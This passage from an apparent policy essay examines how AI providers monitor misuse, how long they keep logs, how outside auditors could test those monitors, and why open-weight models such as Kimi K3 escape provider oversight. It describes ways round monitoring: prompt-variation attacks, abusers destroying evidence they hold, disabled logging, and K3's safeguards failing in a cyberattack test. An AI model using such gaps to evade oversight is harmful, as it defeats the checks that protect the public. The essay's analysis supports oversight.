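Anthropic's main argument for its 30-day rule is that some attacks, such as sending hundreds of small variations of a prompt until one works, are visible only across many requests. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour helps detect stolen customer keys, which attackers used for weeks in the 2026 cases.

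The longer a company keeps logs, the greater the risk to users' privacy. A service with 10 million conversations a day stores 300 million of them under a 30-day retention rule and about 1.8 billion under a six-month rule, nearly all from innocent people. Any of these could leak or interest a government. EU data protection law therefore generally forbids companies to keep personal data for longer than they need it.

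Courts can also order companies to keep and hand over logs for lawsuits unrelated to misuse. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had chosen to delete. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and feared that users who had got around their paywalls would delete the evidence. The order covered free and most paid ChatGPT accounts and ordinary API traffic, but not business customers with zero retention. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but the court later ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

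A malicious-use log could attract the same kind of demand, and a provider can't hand over conversations it didn't keep. This is a strong argument against keeping everyone's conversations for six months or a year. Keeping all traffic for a short period and flagged traffic for longer seems a better compromise, although it preserves little evidence if the monitors are slow to flag traffic.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also trying to search logs without holding them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which business customers keep their prompts and replies in storage they control. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's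 logging requirement, but Anthropic has since announced a similar system. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards analyse a rolling window of traffic that can stay in the customer's cloud account, and send flags directly to the customer.

This should work well when the customer is a victim, such as a bank whose key has been stolen. The bank wants to find the thief, and its staff can read the flagged sessions without exposing clients' information to an AI company. It works less well when the customer is the abuser, like the API customer in the Date Bait scam, because the customer holds the evidence and could destroy it. OpenAI can still act on the signal it receives, and Anthropic's real-time classifiers still run. Both companies limit these arrangements to eligible customers, which probably excludes most scammers.

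### Checking the monitoring from outside

Government institutes and private testers can already check part of a provider's monitoring by attacking its safeguards, with the provider's agreement. These tests can show whether a monitor flags an attack, but not whether anyone acts when it flags a real user.

The EU's AI Office can order a company to provide information or submit to an inspection when the company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. If the company refuses, the EU allows penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it refuses. HaystackID (2026), a company that helps businesses manage legal data, linked the start of the AI Office's full enforcement role to 2 August 2026. The AI Office must publish its decisions against companies. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain relevant documents through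 the authorities that supervise AI products.

These powers are for enforcing the Act, which sets no minimum recall for misuse monitors and no retention period for ordinary chatbots' logs. An inspector could therefore discover that a provider misses most fraud and still find no violation of the Act.

A useful audit would first measure coverage, the share of each product's traffic that the monitors check. The auditor could then open ordinary-looking accounts and run harmful test sessions without telling the monitoring team. If the provider flags 80 out of 100, it probably catches between 71% and 87% of sessions like these. The auditor should also record how long each flag took and whether anyone acted on it. These tests cover only the kinds of misuse that the auditor thought of, so it would help to base some of them on recent investigations by other providers.

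For real traffic, the auditor would need a sample of flags with the reviewers' decisions, the times of those decisions and the results of any appeals. The auditor would also need a record of changes to monitors and thresholds, because a provider could lower its false-positive rate by quietly making a monitor less sensitive. If the provider sent hashes of these records in advance, the auditor could check whether it had edited them since.

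The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns deployers of high-risk systems that they need more than an organisational chart to prove human oversight. They need to show who reviews a problem, what that person may decide, what triggers a review and what happened in practice. The same evidence would be useful from an AI company, since it may promise human review in its policy when its reviewers have time to check only a few of the flags.

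Customers with zero data retention are the hardest to audit. An auditor can still run test sessions and compare traffic counts, but cannot read past conversations unless the customer provides them.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model may have no provider to audit. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Moonshot gets no logs from someone who runs a private copy, and that person can also switch off any logging in the software that runs the model.

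The British and American governments' testing institutes examined the model's hacking abilities that month. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack networks. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network was small and had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-protected company.

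If someone used a private copy for a real attack, investigators would have to rely on the victim's network records, any rented computers and whatever they could seize from the attacker. This evidence might show which systems the attacker entered but not that the attacker used an AI model. A hosting company that offers K3 could monitor its customers and keep logs, but a malicious user can choose one that does neither.

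The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps in the same simulated attack, with their safeguards turned off for the test. In July, an attacker who needed that level of skill still had to use a model whose provider could monitor the traffic. K3 might have been enough to attack a small, poorly defended network.
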